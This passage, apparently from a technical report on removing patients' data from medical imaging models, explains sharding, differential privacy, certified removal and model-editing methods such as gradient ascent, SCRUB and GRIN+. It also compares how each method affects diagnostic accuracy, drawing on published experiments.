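If 40 of the 60,000 patients have the rare disease, each shard has two of them on average. A given shard has none with probability 0.95^40, or about 13%, so two or three of the 20 classifiers would have no examples to learn from. The others would have only a few, and even if one classifier did recognise the disease, averaging its output with the others' could hide that. Huang and Wang note that common conditions already dominate training on clinical data, which weakens a model's ability to recognise rare ones. *Intelligent techniques Lecture12*, a set of university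 slides, reports that SISA performs much worse on under-represented classes in medical imaging, regardless of how the data is sliced. Lecture slides are weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic above.

Putting all 40 patients in one shard would give its classifier a reasonable chance of learning the disease, but the other 19 classifiers would still outvote it. Bourtoule and colleagues consider grouping together the people most likely to withdraw, so that fewer shards need retraining. They warn that this could make predictions less fair if members of a disadvantaged group are more likely to ask for deletion.

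Starting from a pretrained image model recovers much of the lost accuracy. When the researchers started from a network trained on ImageNet and split a different set of photographs into ten shards, accuracy fell by about four points and top-five accuracy by less than one. The classifier then only has to learn from the shards what is specific to the new task.

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) suggests that SISA may have a privacy benefit. It tested a membership inference attack on models after unlearning and attributed SISA's better resistance to the averaging, which reduces any one record's influence on the final prediction. The test used five shards and a non-medical dataset.

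Sharding isn't worthwhile for the hospital group because it would save only a few hours of computing and could slightly reduce accuracy for every future patient. It would save much more computing for a CT foundation model, where one request would take about 225 GPU-hours instead of 4,500. But large models learn difficult tasks from varied data, and small shards are likely to reduce accuracy most under those conditions.

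### Parts that developers can switch off

Some designs keep one large shared model and confine each group's data to a small removable part. Chen and Shu recommend a shared backbone with a separate adapter for each hospital. The *backbone* is the large part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing it. An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that adjusts the result for one hospital. If a hospital leaves, the partners delete its adapter. To remove a single patient, that patient's hospital retrains only its own adapter without the patient's images.

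Deleting a hospital's adapter removes its data exactly only if the backbone was not trained on that data. If the partners trained the backbone on all their hospitals' images before adding adapters, deleting the adapter leaves most of that hospital's influence in the model. The design works best with a backbone that was trained on other data and then frozen, so that later training does not change its weights.

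*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a similar design called S3T for data from a single organisation. Developers divide the data into slices and train one small set of layers on each slice in turn. If there are five slices and a withdrawn patient's images are in slice 4, the developers switch off the layers for slices 4 and 5, because the layers for slice 5 were trained on top of those for slice 4. The model works again immediately without retraining, but it loses what it learned from the other patients in those two slices.

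Deleting a patient in slice 1 would mean removing all five sets of layers. S3T therefore trains several copies with the slices in different orders, so that a slice used first in one copy is used near the end in another. Training the copies takes more computing at first, but the model can handle more deletion requests before it needs retraining.

*SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) also adapts a large model to data split into shards, to limit the expected computation needed for removal. Using more shards reduces that computation but leaves each part of the model with less data to learn from, so these designs reduce the trade-off in SISA without eliminating it.

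### Limiting every patient's influence from the start

Differential privacy instead limits what the model can learn from each patient, so that little remains to remove. To protect whole patients, the training software adds up the effect of all of a patient's images in a batch, caps the total at a fixed maximum, and adds random noise before changing the weights. Image-level protection caps the effect of each image separately.

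For a patient with several images, a privacy guarantee set per image is much weaker than one set per patient. Under the strictest form of differential privacy, including a protected record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1 for each patient, that factor is about 2.7. With ε = 1 for each image, a patient with six images has a guarantee of only ε = 6, which allows a factor of about 400. The actual effect is usually much smaller, but the developer can promise only that it won't exceed this limit.

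Experts disagree about whether this counts as removal. Bourtoule and colleagues say it does not, because the patient's influence is small but never zero. Reducing it to zero would require ε = 0 for everyone, and the model could then learn nothing. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) argue in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* that if a model never memorised its training data, nobody needs to worry about removing that data.

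Even on their view, the guarantee weakens as more patients withdraw. If the guarantee for one patient is ε, the guarantee for ten patients together is 10ε, so a developer who expects ten withdrawals has to start with a limit ten times as strict, which requires more noise. Guo and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most differentially private models lost significant accuracy even with weak protection. Knolle and colleagues were more optimistic in 2026, citing recent work in which models with strong guarantees performed nearly as well as unprotected ones. A hospital group would still need to check this on its own rare diseases, since noise hides details that only a few patients supply.

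### Certified removal

Guo and colleagues also propose a middle course, in which developers edit the model after a request and prove a limit on how much influence remains. They call it *certified removal*. Using the earlier notation, D is the training data, A is the training procedure, F is the patient's data and R is the removal procedure. For every possible set of models T,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(R(D, A(D), F) is in T) / P(A(D without F) is in T) ≤ e^ε

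The top of the fraction is the chance that editing the old model produces a model in T, and the bottom is the chance that retraining does. If ε = 0, the two chances are always equal and the removal is exact. If ε = 0.1, no result is more than about 11% more likely after editing than after retraining, so an attacker who studies the edited model learns very little about whether it was ever trained on the patient's data. A looser version lets the limit fail with a small probability, δ.

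The definition compares probabilities because weights that are close to the retrained ones can still reveal that a patient's data was used in training. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that has a separate weight for each training record. Retraining without a record would make that record's weight exactly zero. If an edit leaves the weight at 0.001, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees the weight can tell that the record was used.

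Their method has two parts. During training, the developer adds a random term to the error that the model tries to minimise. After a request, the developer estimates how far the patient's data pulled the weights and moves them back in one step:

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹ × Δ

Here Δ measures the removed data's pull on the old weights, and H measures the curvature of the error on the remaining data around those weights. The step is approximate, but the researchers can calculate an upper limit on its inaccuracy, and the random term added during training hides an inaccuracy of that size. Each removal uses up part of a fixed budget, and the developer has to retrain when the budget runs out.

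In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise scenes in a million photographs, using a backbone trained on other images. The classifiers could support more than 10,000 removals, at about half a second each. The added randomness lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Unusual records needed larger corrections. In a test with handwritten digits, oddly shaped ones were the hardest to remove, so a patient with unusual anatomy would probably use up more of the budget than one with an ordinary chest.

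The guarantee does not carry over easily to deep networks. The proof only works if the error function is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, so that one step can move the weights close to where retraining would put them. A deep network's error function has many low points, so the limit on the mistake no longer holds. The calculation also becomes very large. For a network with 1.5 million weights, the size of the small models in the patient audit, H contains more than two trillion numbers and would take up about nine terabytes.

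Developers can get around this by freezing the backbone and certifying removal only from a simple final layer. But such a layer is quick to retrain, so they have little need for certified removal there. In the experiment with a million photographs, retraining the classifiers took about two minutes.

### When the patient is in someone else's backbone

Many hospitals buy or download a backbone and train only a small classifier on top of it. If the withdrawn patient's scans were in the backbone's training data, retraining the classifier will not remove them. Porter and colleagues make the same point about foundation models, where a hospital can unlearn only what its own training added.

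Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the backbone was trained on public data that nobody needs to remove. This assumption is weak in medicine, because public datasets such as CheXpert, which helped train RAD-DINO, contain real patients' scans. Backbones can also be built from earlier models. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* further trained RAD-DINO and another existing model on millions more X-rays, so a patient in the original training data may have influenced the newer versions too.

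The hospital group could ask the supplier whether the patient's images were in the training data. The supplier may not know, especially if it received them without names. If it finds them, it can retrain the backbone without them, but this step takes most of the computing time. In *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), which covers models for brain activity scans, training the backbones took 91.5% of about 10,347 GPU-hours, and testing them on particular tasks took the rest. Every customer would then have to retrain its classifier, because one fitted to the old backbone's outputs may not work with the new one's.

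Removal without the supplier's data is still a research problem. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) addresses it, but such a method would also have to overcome the difficulties of certifying removal from deep networks.

Replacing the backbone may be easier. The classifiers in *MedicalPatchNet* started from a network trained on everyday photographs and took about four hours to train on CheXpert. A hospital group that did the same would have no patients to remove from the backbone, though it would need to check whether its diagnostic AUC fell. If it prefers a medical backbone, it can ask for a list of the training datasets before buying, and for a contract that requires the supplier to act on withdrawals and provide evidence that it has.

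## How do methods that edit the trained model work?

Editing methods change the trained model's weights in minutes or hours, without repeating the whole training run. Most of them make the model's predictions on the removed patient's images worse, or at least different, and use other patients' images to limit the loss of diagnostic skill.

Each method targets a substitute for the retrained reference, such as a high error on the patient's images or a large distance from the old model's answers. None can target the reference directly, because a developer who had that model would simply use it. The typical failures come from differences between the substitute and what retraining would have produced. Suppose the pneumonia classifier gives one of the withdrawn patient's X-rays a probability of 0.99, and retraining would give 0.90. A good edit would lower the probability to 0.90 and change almost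 nothing else.

### Running the training rule backwards

Ordinary training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. *Gradient ascent* reverses the sign and applies the rule to the forget set:

new weights = old weights + (step size × gradient of the error on the forget set)

This raises the error on the patient's six X-rays, but the rule sets no limit on the increase. A classifier's error on one image is usually −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label. The error is 0.01 at *p* = 0.99, 0.69 at 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01, with no upper limit. The push on the classifier's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, so ascent starts slowly on an image the classifier has learned well, speeds up as the prediction gets worse, and doesn't stop when *p* falls to 0.90. Other patients' diagnoses depend on the same weights, so they get worse too.

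Developers therefore usually add ordinary training on the retain set. *RULER* (2026), a study of how to check unlearning, calls this combination NegGrad+ and runs it for ten passes through the data, and ascent alone for five. The result can depend heavily on how many passes the developer chooses. In *To forget is to preserve*, Singh, Singh and Arora (2026) trained a model to outline the brain in MRI scans of ten people, then tried to remove two of them with a combined rule. After 20 passes, the Dice score on the other eight had fallen from 0.91 to 0.86. After 50 passes, it was 0.46, and the score on the two removed people was zero.

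Another way to reverse training is to record which images were in each batch and how the batch changed the weights, then subtract the changes from every batch that included the patient's images. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) points out that this takes a lot of storage and can approximate retraining poorly, because later batches started from weights the patient's images had already affected.

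For the hospital group, ten passes in batches of 100 images would produce 20,000 updates. If the network had 11 million weights, these updates would fill almost 900 gigabytes. The group would have to store all of them because it can't know in advance which patients will withdraw. Singh and colleagues call such storage impractical for long training runs on 3D scans. FedEraser, the one slow method in Chen and Shu's timings, also replays stored history.

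### Training longer on everyone else

A gentler method deletes the patient's images and continues ordinary training on the retain set. It relies on *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of networks to lose what they learned earlier when they train on something new.

However, the retain set makes up 99.997% of the classifier's original training data, and the classifier already fits it well. Further training on it therefore produces small gradients and barely changes the weights, so what the classifier learned from the six missing X-rays remains.

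Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, tested ways to remove half the training images from a classifier of everyday photographs. A model retrained without those images recognised 91% of them. Models edited by further training, gradient ascent or an influence-function method still recognised more than 99.9%, so these edits had changed little. Gradient ascent can evidently remove too little or too much, depending on its settings.

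Some developers save time by freezing the early layers of the network and retraining only the last ones. They either continue from the existing weights (CF-k) or restart those layers from random values (EU-k). The patient's influence on the frozen layers remains. Zhou and colleagues tried both methods on handwritten digits and concluded from their audit that changing the last few layers was not enough.

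### Estimating where retraining would lead

Influence-function and Newton methods estimate the weights the model would have if it were retrained without the removed data. They use the same step as certified removal, dividing the gradient of the error on the removed data (Δ) by the curvature of the error (H).

For a model with a single weight, if Δ is 0.02 and H is 4, the error forms a steep valley, and removing the patient moves its lowest point by only 0.02 / 4 = 0.005. If H is 0.1, the valley is shallow and the step is 0.2. Underestimating H by just 0.05 would then double the step to 0.4. Huang and Wang argue that rare diseases cause this problem because they have few examples and therefore low curvature, which makes the estimates unreliable for the patients who are hardest to replace.

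In a real network, the curvatures form a table with one entry for every pair of weights. The software can avoid inverting this table by solving for the step approximately, as *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) does with a standard method called conjugate gradients. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) describes a version that takes one Newton step and then adds random noise to hide the remaining error.

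If patients withdraw one after another, each removal after the first starts from a model that is already an approximation. Some designs keep an unpublished copy of the model as the starting point for the next removal. The hospital group would have to protect that copy as carefully as the published one.

Removing a patient's images might take less computation when several of them are similar. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) proposes calculating the update for one data point and rescaling it for others that resemble it. This would suit six X-rays of the same chest, but it adds another approximation.

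Removing a set of similar images can also cause problems. According to *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026), Newton methods lose their guarantees when the forget set is not a random sample, because its removal changes the make-up of the remaining data. This could happen if a hospital with its own scanners and mix of diseases withdrew its data, but removing six images out of 200,000 would hardly have that effect.

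### Copying the old model selectively

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Kurmanji and colleagues use it for unlearning in a method called SCRUB. The old classifier is the teacher and stays fixed. The student starts as an exact copy, and training then reduces this quantity:

α × (average distance from the teacher on the retain set) + γ × (ordinary error on the retain set) − (average distance from the teacher on the forget set)

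The numbers α and γ set how much the retained patients count. "Distance" here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the student's predictions for the withdrawn patient away from the teacher's.

The two aims conflict, and Kurmanji and colleagues found that training on both at once made the error fluctuate. SCRUB therefore alternates between a pass through the forget set to increase the distance and a pass through the retain set to reduce it. It finishes with extra passes through the retain set to repair any damage.

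SCRUB can also push the student too far from the teacher. If the teacher gives the patient's X-ray a probability of 0.99, the distance between their predictions is 0.07 when the student gives 0.90, 0.64 when it gives 0.50 and 2.2 when it gives 0.10. SCRUB's objective therefore keeps improving as the student moves well past the prediction a retrained model would give. An unusually bad prediction can reveal that someone removed the X-ray.

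Kurmanji and colleagues' remedy is to "rewind". They save the student after every pass and, at the end, measure its error on validation images of the same kind as the forget set. Because the student never trained on those images, this error is an estimate of how a model would do on similar patients it had never seen. They then return to the saved version whose error on the forget set is closest to that estimate.

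This is a sensible way to find a stopping point without retraining. It is harder to apply to a single patient, because with six images the error rate can change only in steps of about 17 percentage points. A patient with unusual anatomy may also have no close match among the validation images.

### Changing only some of the weights

If the patient's influence were concentrated in a small share of the weights, an edit could leave the rest unchanged. SalUn, a widely used method, calculates the gradient of the forgetting error on the data to be removed and changes only the weights where that gradient is large.

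Bai and colleagues add the gradients for forgetting and retaining to explain why skipping weights can help. Suppose the forgetting gradient for one weight is +0.50 and the retaining gradient is −0.48. The total is only 0.02 because any small change to the weight that helps one aim harms the other. Their own method applies the same idea to directions of change across a whole layer instead of single weights.

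GRIN+, Huang and Wang's method for unbalanced medical data, goes further and ranks the weights by a ratio. It works in four stages.

1. *Score.* Calculate the gradient of the error on the forget set (G_f) and on the retain set (G_r). Each weight's score is |G_f| / (|G_r| + ε), where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A high score marks a weight that matters a lot for the patient and little for everyone else.
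2. *Adjust for rare classes.* Multiply the score by N / (C × n), where N is the number of images in the forget set, C is the number of classes and n is the number of forget-set images in the class concerned.
3. *Select.* Keep the highest-scoring share of the weights, for example 10% or 20%, and freeze the rest.
4. *Update.* Change each selected weight by α × (G_f − G_r) × r. This direction is a compromise between raising the error on the forget set and limiting the damage to the retain set. The factor r should shrink any change that would harm the retained patients.

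The update happens once, which makes GRIN+ fast. On brain MRI scans it took about a seventeenth of the time of retraining.

### GRIN+ with two weights

In this example, the model has only two weights, ε is 0.01, α is 0.1, and the developer changes one of the two.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gradient | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Retain gradient | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Score | 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 | 1.00 / 0.50 = 2 |
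| Selected? | Yes | No |
| Change | 0.1 × (0.90 − 0.09) × 0.5 ≈ 0.04 | 0 |

Weight B has the larger forget gradient, so plain gradient ascent would change it more than weight A, but GRIN+ selects A. Raising A by 0.04 increases the error on the patient's images by about 0.036 and the error on other patients' images by about 0.004. Raising B by the same amount would increase the error on other patients' images by about 0.020.

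The ratio therefore works as Huang and Wang intend, but the two safeguards are harder to understand. If all six of the patient's X-rays show pneumonia and the classifier has two classes, the class weight is 6 / (2 × 6) = 0.5 for every weight in the model. This changes the scores to 4.5 and 1 but leaves the selection the same. The formula also counts classes within the forget set rather than the training set, so six images of a very rare disease would get the same class weight of 0.5 as six images of a common one.

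The factor r has a similar problem. Its formula is 1 − 0.5 × |cos|, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the planned change and the retain gradient. The cosine between two nonzero single numbers is always 1 or −1, so r is always 0.5. It halves every change, harmful or not, and halving α would have the same effect.

Huang and Wang nevertheless report that both safeguards helped on the brain scans. The ratio alone left accuracy on the retain set at 65%. The class weight raised it to 82%, and the factor r raised it to 84%. Smaller steps might explain the second gain. The first is harder to explain. The software may apply the class weight differently from the published formula, perhaps to each image's gradient before summing the gradients. A hospital should read the code before it relies on GRIN+ to protect accuracy on rare diseases.

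The experiments also removed a random 10% of the images rather than all the images from particular patients. On the smallest dataset, 780 breast ultrasound images, the edit reduced accuracy far more than retraining did.

### When the output is an outline

A segmentation model labels every pixel of a scan, or every voxel (a 3D pixel), so developers need a different substitute for "wrong". Singh and colleagues tried several on their brain scans:

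- Random labels for every voxel of the removed people's scans, drawn again on each pass, cut the Dice score for those two people from 0.92 to 0.06. The score for the other eight fell from 0.91 to 0.76.
- Pulling the network's internal description of the removed people towards the average of the others wrecked the model, with a Dice score of 0.13 on the retained scans.
- Freezing the decoder, the part that turns the description into an outline, and changing only the rest eventually left the model better on the removed people than on the retained ones.

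Singh and colleagues count a Dice score near zero on the removed people's scans as success. A model retrained without those people could normally still outline their brains, so by that standard a score near zero would usually be a failure. The edits took 77 to 200 seconds, while fine-tuning the original model had taken only 400 seconds.

In *Erase to Retain*, Datta and Alam (2025) removed images from a model that outlines skin lesions. They left its 25 million weights frozen and added a *low-rank* update, which describes the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. A 512-by-512 layer has 262,144 weights, but a rank-8 update to it needs only 8 × (512 + 512) = 8,192 numbers. In total, they trained 2.93% as many weights as the original model had.

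Training on the retain set uses the correct outlines as targets and penalizes departures from the old model. On the forget set, the target is an empty outline, as if there were no lesion.

This target is risky because the removed patients' lesions look like other people's, so the model partly learns to overlook real disease. Its outlines got worse on retained patients too.

Freezing the weights also makes the edit reversible, because removing the added update restores the old model. Datta and Alam list this as an advantage, but for a patient who asked for erasure, it means the old model still exists. The hospital group would at least have to merge the update into the weights, then delete the separate update and every copy of the old model. Even then, the edit may only mask the patient's influence.

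### When each image comes with a report

Some models take both an X-ray and the radiologist's report as input. Such a model may have learned about a patient from the image, the text and the combination of the two, so editing only the part that processes images could leave in place what it learned from the text and the combination.

Hardan, Taratynova and colleagues (2025), in *Forget-MI*, worked on a model that grades fluid in the lungs, trained on 6,742 pairs of X-rays and reports from 1,663 patients. The model turns the image and the text into separate lists of numbers and then into a joint list. Forget-MI adds up four terms:

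- two push the new model's separate and joint lists for the removed patients away from the old model's
- two hold the separate and joint lists for retained patients close to the old model's.

The researchers removed every study belonging to a patient, and they kept the usual mix of patients with many studies and patients with few.

Before comparing the lists, the researchers also add a little noise to the removed patient's image and text in the old model, so that the edit covers a small neighbourhood around each record. Without the noise, the edited model did little better than guessing on new patients. However, the neighbourhood may include other people with similar chests, and the researchers acknowledge that the method did worse on the less common grades.

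On each pass, Forget-MI uses only as many retained records as there are records to forget. The smallest forget set in the experiments was 3% of the data, or about 200 records. If the forget set were only the withdrawn patient's six X-rays, 30 passes would use at most 180 retained images, which could easily include no cases of a rare disease. The edits took up to five hours, compared with up to 14 for retraining.

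### Making the model wrong on purpose

*Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (Nahass, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assigns each image a specific wrong label. To choose that label, the method changes the image's pixels in small steps that increase the model's error, adding some random noise to avoid getting stuck, to find a nearby version across the model's decision boundary. It gives the original image the label that the old model assigns to this altered version, then trains the model on the new labels. Training on the retain set at the same time is optional.

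The pneumonia classifier has only two answers, so the nearest wrong answer for a patient with pneumonia is "no pneumonia". The edit would train the classifier to miss the disease in a patient who has withdrawn their data but may well return to the same hospital.

Nahass and colleagues designed the method for maintenance, for example when a hospital retires a scanner and no longer wants its images to shape the model. They say that for a privacy request, the edited model should be compared with a retrained one. In their test with one type of retinal camera, a model retrained without that camera's images still classified 55% of new images from it correctly, while the edited model classified 10% correctly.

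In *Adaptive feature unlearning for trustworthy medical imaging privacy*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise methods that change a model's answers but leave its internal description of the patient intact. Their method, AdaptForget, edits that description. It uses out-of-distribution images, which are unlike the training data, as a guide for separating the forgotten records from the retained ones. It can remove a single record immediately. They tested it on tissue slides, skin images and two kinds of eye scan.

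These methods measure success partly by how far the forgotten records end up from the retained ones. This could push the forgotten records too far away, because a classifier that never saw the withdrawn patient would probably still place an ordinary chest X-ray among other ordinary ones.

### An early attempt to combine forgetting with an audit

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues combined removing data with checking whether it was gone. They used the old model to train a smaller student model on a quarter to three-quarters of the training data. On every pass, an audit estimated whether the student still showed signs of the removed data, and they added the result to the error that training reduced. They tested the method on chest X-rays and other data.

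The audit compares groups of images statistically. With a single image, it gave the same result whether or not the image had been in the training set. Zhou and colleagues accept that the method can't remove an individual's data, and they suggest that hospitals store requests until they have enough for a batch. A batch of 100 X-rays, the smaller size they tested, would require requests from about 17 patients with six X-rays each. AdaptForget, which two of the same researchers worked on, is partly a response to this limit.

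### What the hospital must still have when the patient asks

Every method in the table starts from the old model. They differ in what else they need.

| Method | The patient's images | The retain set | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Yes | Not strictly, but most versions use it | None |
| Undoing stored updates | No | No | A record of every batch and weight change |
| Further training | No | Yes | None |
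| Newton step | Not always | Yes | Added noise, for a proven limit |
| SCRUB | Yes | Yes | Similar validation images, for rewinding |
| GRIN+ | Yes | Yes | Validation images, to choose the step size |
| Erase to Retain | Yes | Yes | None |
| Forget-MI | Yes, with the reports | A sample | None |
| Relabelling (Nahass and colleagues) | Yes | Optional | None |
| Audit-guided distillation (Zhou and colleagues) | Yes, from many patients | A part | Images never used in training, for the audit |

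AdaptForget needs suitable out-of-distribution images as well as the patient's own.

A hospital that bought its classifier may not have the retain set. *IMU* (2025) describes an influence-based method that uses only the model and the forget set, and *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (2025) generates artificial images to replace the missing retain set. Artificial images are a doubtful substitute in medicine, since they would have to include the rare diseases that the edit might make the model worse at diagnosing.

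A more awkward problem is that most editing methods have to process the patient's own images again, often many times, to remove their influence. A hospital group that deletes the six X-rays from the training set on the day the request arrives can no longer use most of the methods in the table. A developer can sometimes calculate a Newton step without the images. If training has reached the lowest point of the error, the pull of the patient's images on the model's weights exactly balances the pull of everyone else's, so the developer can calculate one from the other. Deep networks seldom reach that point exactly.

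The group could copy the images again from the hospital archive, which usually has to keep the originals. It would need to shrink and crop them exactly as before, and it would be using the patient's medical record for a purpose the patient had just refused. If the images came from a research collection whose organisers promised to destroy the data, there may be no archived copy.

It is more practical to move the six images and their labels out of the training set into a restricted folder, use them only for the edit and its checks, and set a date for deleting them. Handling requests in batches delays that deletion. The group also has to delete what the edit leaves behind, including relabelled or noisy copies of the images, stored gradients, the old model that served as teacher and the model versions saved for rewinding. Retraining avoids these steps because the group can delete the training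 copies immediately and start the run whenever a processor is free.

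## What happens to diagnostic accuracy after removal?

If a hospital retrains a model without a few patients' data, diagnostic accuracy hardly changes. If it edits the trained model, the loss ranges from nothing to almost all of the model's skill, depending on the method, its settings and how hard the removed data is to replace. An average over all patients can also hide a serious loss for a small group, such as people with the same disease as the patients whose data was removed.

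In *Machine Unlearning for Medical Imaging*, Nasirigerdeh, Razmi and colleagues (2024) found that edited models did well on both the retained and the removed images and showed no bias against male or female patients. But the models became worse at reading new images, especially after larger removals. A hospital that tested an edited model only on the images it already had would miss this decline. Finding suitable settings for the methods took extra computing, and the researchers warned that the methods might affect easy and hard images differently.

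Forget-MI, the method for X-rays paired with reports, had similar trouble. *A new playbook for patient privacy in the age of foundation models*, from MBZUAI, the university behind the method, acknowledges that performance on new patients became harder to protect when the forget set reached about 10% of the data. A peer reviewer for MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, objected to "significant performance degradation on the test set".

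### Three sources of lost accuracy

A removal can make a model less accurate for three reasons:

- *Less data.* The model learns from fewer patients.
- *Unrepresentative withdrawals.* The patients who leave differ from those who stay, so the retain set no longer resembles the people the model will diagnose.
- *Editing damage.* Changing the weights harms what the model learned from everyone else.

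To measure all three, a hospital would need the retrained reference and one more model, retrained after removing the same number of patients at random. Then

less data = old model − model retrained after random removal

unrepresentative withdrawals = model retrained after random removal − retrained reference

editing damage = retrained reference − edited model

where each term is an accuracy score, such as diagnostic AUC. The three losses add up to the whole difference between the old model and the edited one. Retraining avoids only the editing damage. An edit that matches the retrained reference perfectly can therefore still leave the hospital with a worse classifier than it had before.

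Chen, Thakur and colleagues (2026) published figures that separate two of these losses in *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records*. (This Chen is not the co-author of *Lethe*.) The researchers worked with health records, so their results apply to imaging only by analogy. They trained one model on about 86,000 records from Oxford hospitals to detect COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. They removed records at random in steps of 1%, starting each edit from the result of the previous one, and tested the model on later patients. Its diagnostic AUC before any removal was 0.880.

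| Method | 1% removed | 5% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.875 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.879 | 0.858 | 0.839 |
| Newton step | 0.876 | 0.851 | 0.840 |
| SCRUB | 0.869 | 0.834 | 0.799 |
| Chen and colleagues' own method | 0.877 | 0.872 | 0.862 |

After 10% of the records were removed, the retrained model lost 0.005 because it had less data to learn from. The model edited with SCRUB lost 0.081, and the additional 0.076 is due to editing damage. The researchers chose the records at random, so unrepresentative withdrawals did not contribute to either loss.

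The damage built up over ten edits. After the first, every method's AUC was within 0.01 of the retrained model's. Better settings might have prevented some of the later damage, since the researchers only required the existing methods to keep the AUC above 0.7, a low threshold for a model that started at 0.880.

### Twelve methods and eight tasks

In *Lethe*, the broadest comparison on medical images, Chen and Shu tested twelve editing methods on 16 datasets. The eight tasks were classifying images, classifying 3D scans, outlining lesions, locating lesions, removing noise from CT scans, converting one type of MRI scan into another, aligning scans and answering questions about images. Each removal request covered everything from one hospital, every image with a certain label, or a random sample of images. The researchers compared every result with a retrained reference. After most edits, the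 remaining hospitals trained the shared model for five more rounds to repair it, so the scores below include some repair.

The table shows performance on the remaining hospitals' data after one hospital left. FedQUIT is a distillation method whose teacher is the old model with its score for the correct answer suppressed.

| Task | Before removal | Retrained | Gradient ascent | FedQUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
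| Blood cells | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Organs on CT images | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Colon tissue | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Retinal scans | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Endoscopy images | Not given | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Lymph-node slides | Not given | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Organs in 3D scans | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Outlining polyps (Dice score) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
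| Questions about radiology images | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Gradient ascent ruined the image classifiers. On the retinal scans, the edited model correctly classified all the images from the hospital whose data had been removed, but only a third of the rest. It had probably started giving the same answer for every image, and that answer happened to be right for that hospital's images.

Eight of the eleven methods Chen and Shu tried on this request kept blood-cell accuracy between 0.56 and 0.67. Several scored higher than the retrained model, which is not necessarily a good sign because they started from a model trained on the departed hospital's data and may have kept some of that advantage.

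Gradient ascent did not harm the model that outlines polyps, but it may not have removed much of the departed hospital's data, because a membership inference attack on that hospital's images still reached an AUC of 0.77. In four other tasks (removing noise, converting MRI scans, aligning scans and locating lesions), scores stayed close to those of the retrained reference with nearly every method. The main exception was NoT, which reverses the sign of the weights in the network's first layer.

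### Why the request matters more than the method

Chen and Shu conclude that the difficulty of the removal request affects the result more than the choice of method. A request is easy when other hospitals have similar cases, because the model can learn the same things from them. Most methods then do about equally well. In a statistical ranking, the only significant difference was that gradient-ascent methods did worse than the gentler ones.

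The methods differed more on harder removal requests. When the researchers removed every blood-cell image with a certain label, accuracy on the other cells was 0.64 with retraining and 0.65 with FedQUIT. It fell to 0.27 with FedCARE, a method that limits gradient ascent to directions that should not harm the retained data. When the departing hospital held the only examples of one cell type, retraining scored 0.67, FedCARE 0.39, and another method, BFU, zero.

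Gradient ascent failed even on easy requests, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the difficulty of the request. A method that preserves accuracy on one network can also reduce it on another. When Chen and Shu switched from a small classifier to the larger ResNet-18, FedQUIT scored 13 percentage points lower than retraining on blood cell images and 14 points lower on CT images of organs. On the 3D organ scans, the retrained model scored 0.31 and every edited model scored between 0.13 and 0.18.

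The researchers suggest estimating in advance how difficult each removal request will be. A hospital group would check how many similar cases remain, whether one hospital supplied all of them, and how much that hospital's data differs from the rest. It would make a quick edit to the model for easy requests and retrain it for hard ones.

### Removing individual images

The smallest removal requests in *Lethe* are the most similar to a patient withdrawing their data, and even these could severely damage the model. Chen and Shu removed a random 10% of images, but they describe the sample both as 10% of one hospital's images and as 10% of every hospital's. With 20 hospitals, 10% of one hospital's images would average about 0.5% of all the data.

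| Images | Retrained | Gradient ascent | FedQUIT | FedCARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Organs on CT images | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Colon tissue | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Retinal scans | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Endoscopy images | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Gradient ascent did no harm on blood cells but destroyed the CT classifier, although both removal requests were of the same kind. A hospital therefore can't assume a method is safe because it worked on another kind of image. FedCARE was worst at outlining skin lesions, where its Dice score on the retained images was 0.42, compared with 0.88 for retraining. It had scored 0.76 after a whole hospital's data was removed, so removing less data does not guarantee a smaller loss of accuracy.

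### What the saved time is worth

In Chen and Shu's tests, slower methods did not preserve accuracy better than faster ones. The two fastest were FedDNI, which adds noise to the model, and FUSED, which trains small adapters on the retained data. Both kept accuracy on blood-cell images above the retrained model's. They ran roughly 80 to 107 times as fast as retraining, compared with 22 to 26 times for gradient ascent.

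These timings cover the edit but not the five repair rounds. Full training took 150 rounds, so if every round takes equally long, the repair adds one-thirtieth of the retraining time. Including it reduces the best result from 107 times as fast to about 23:

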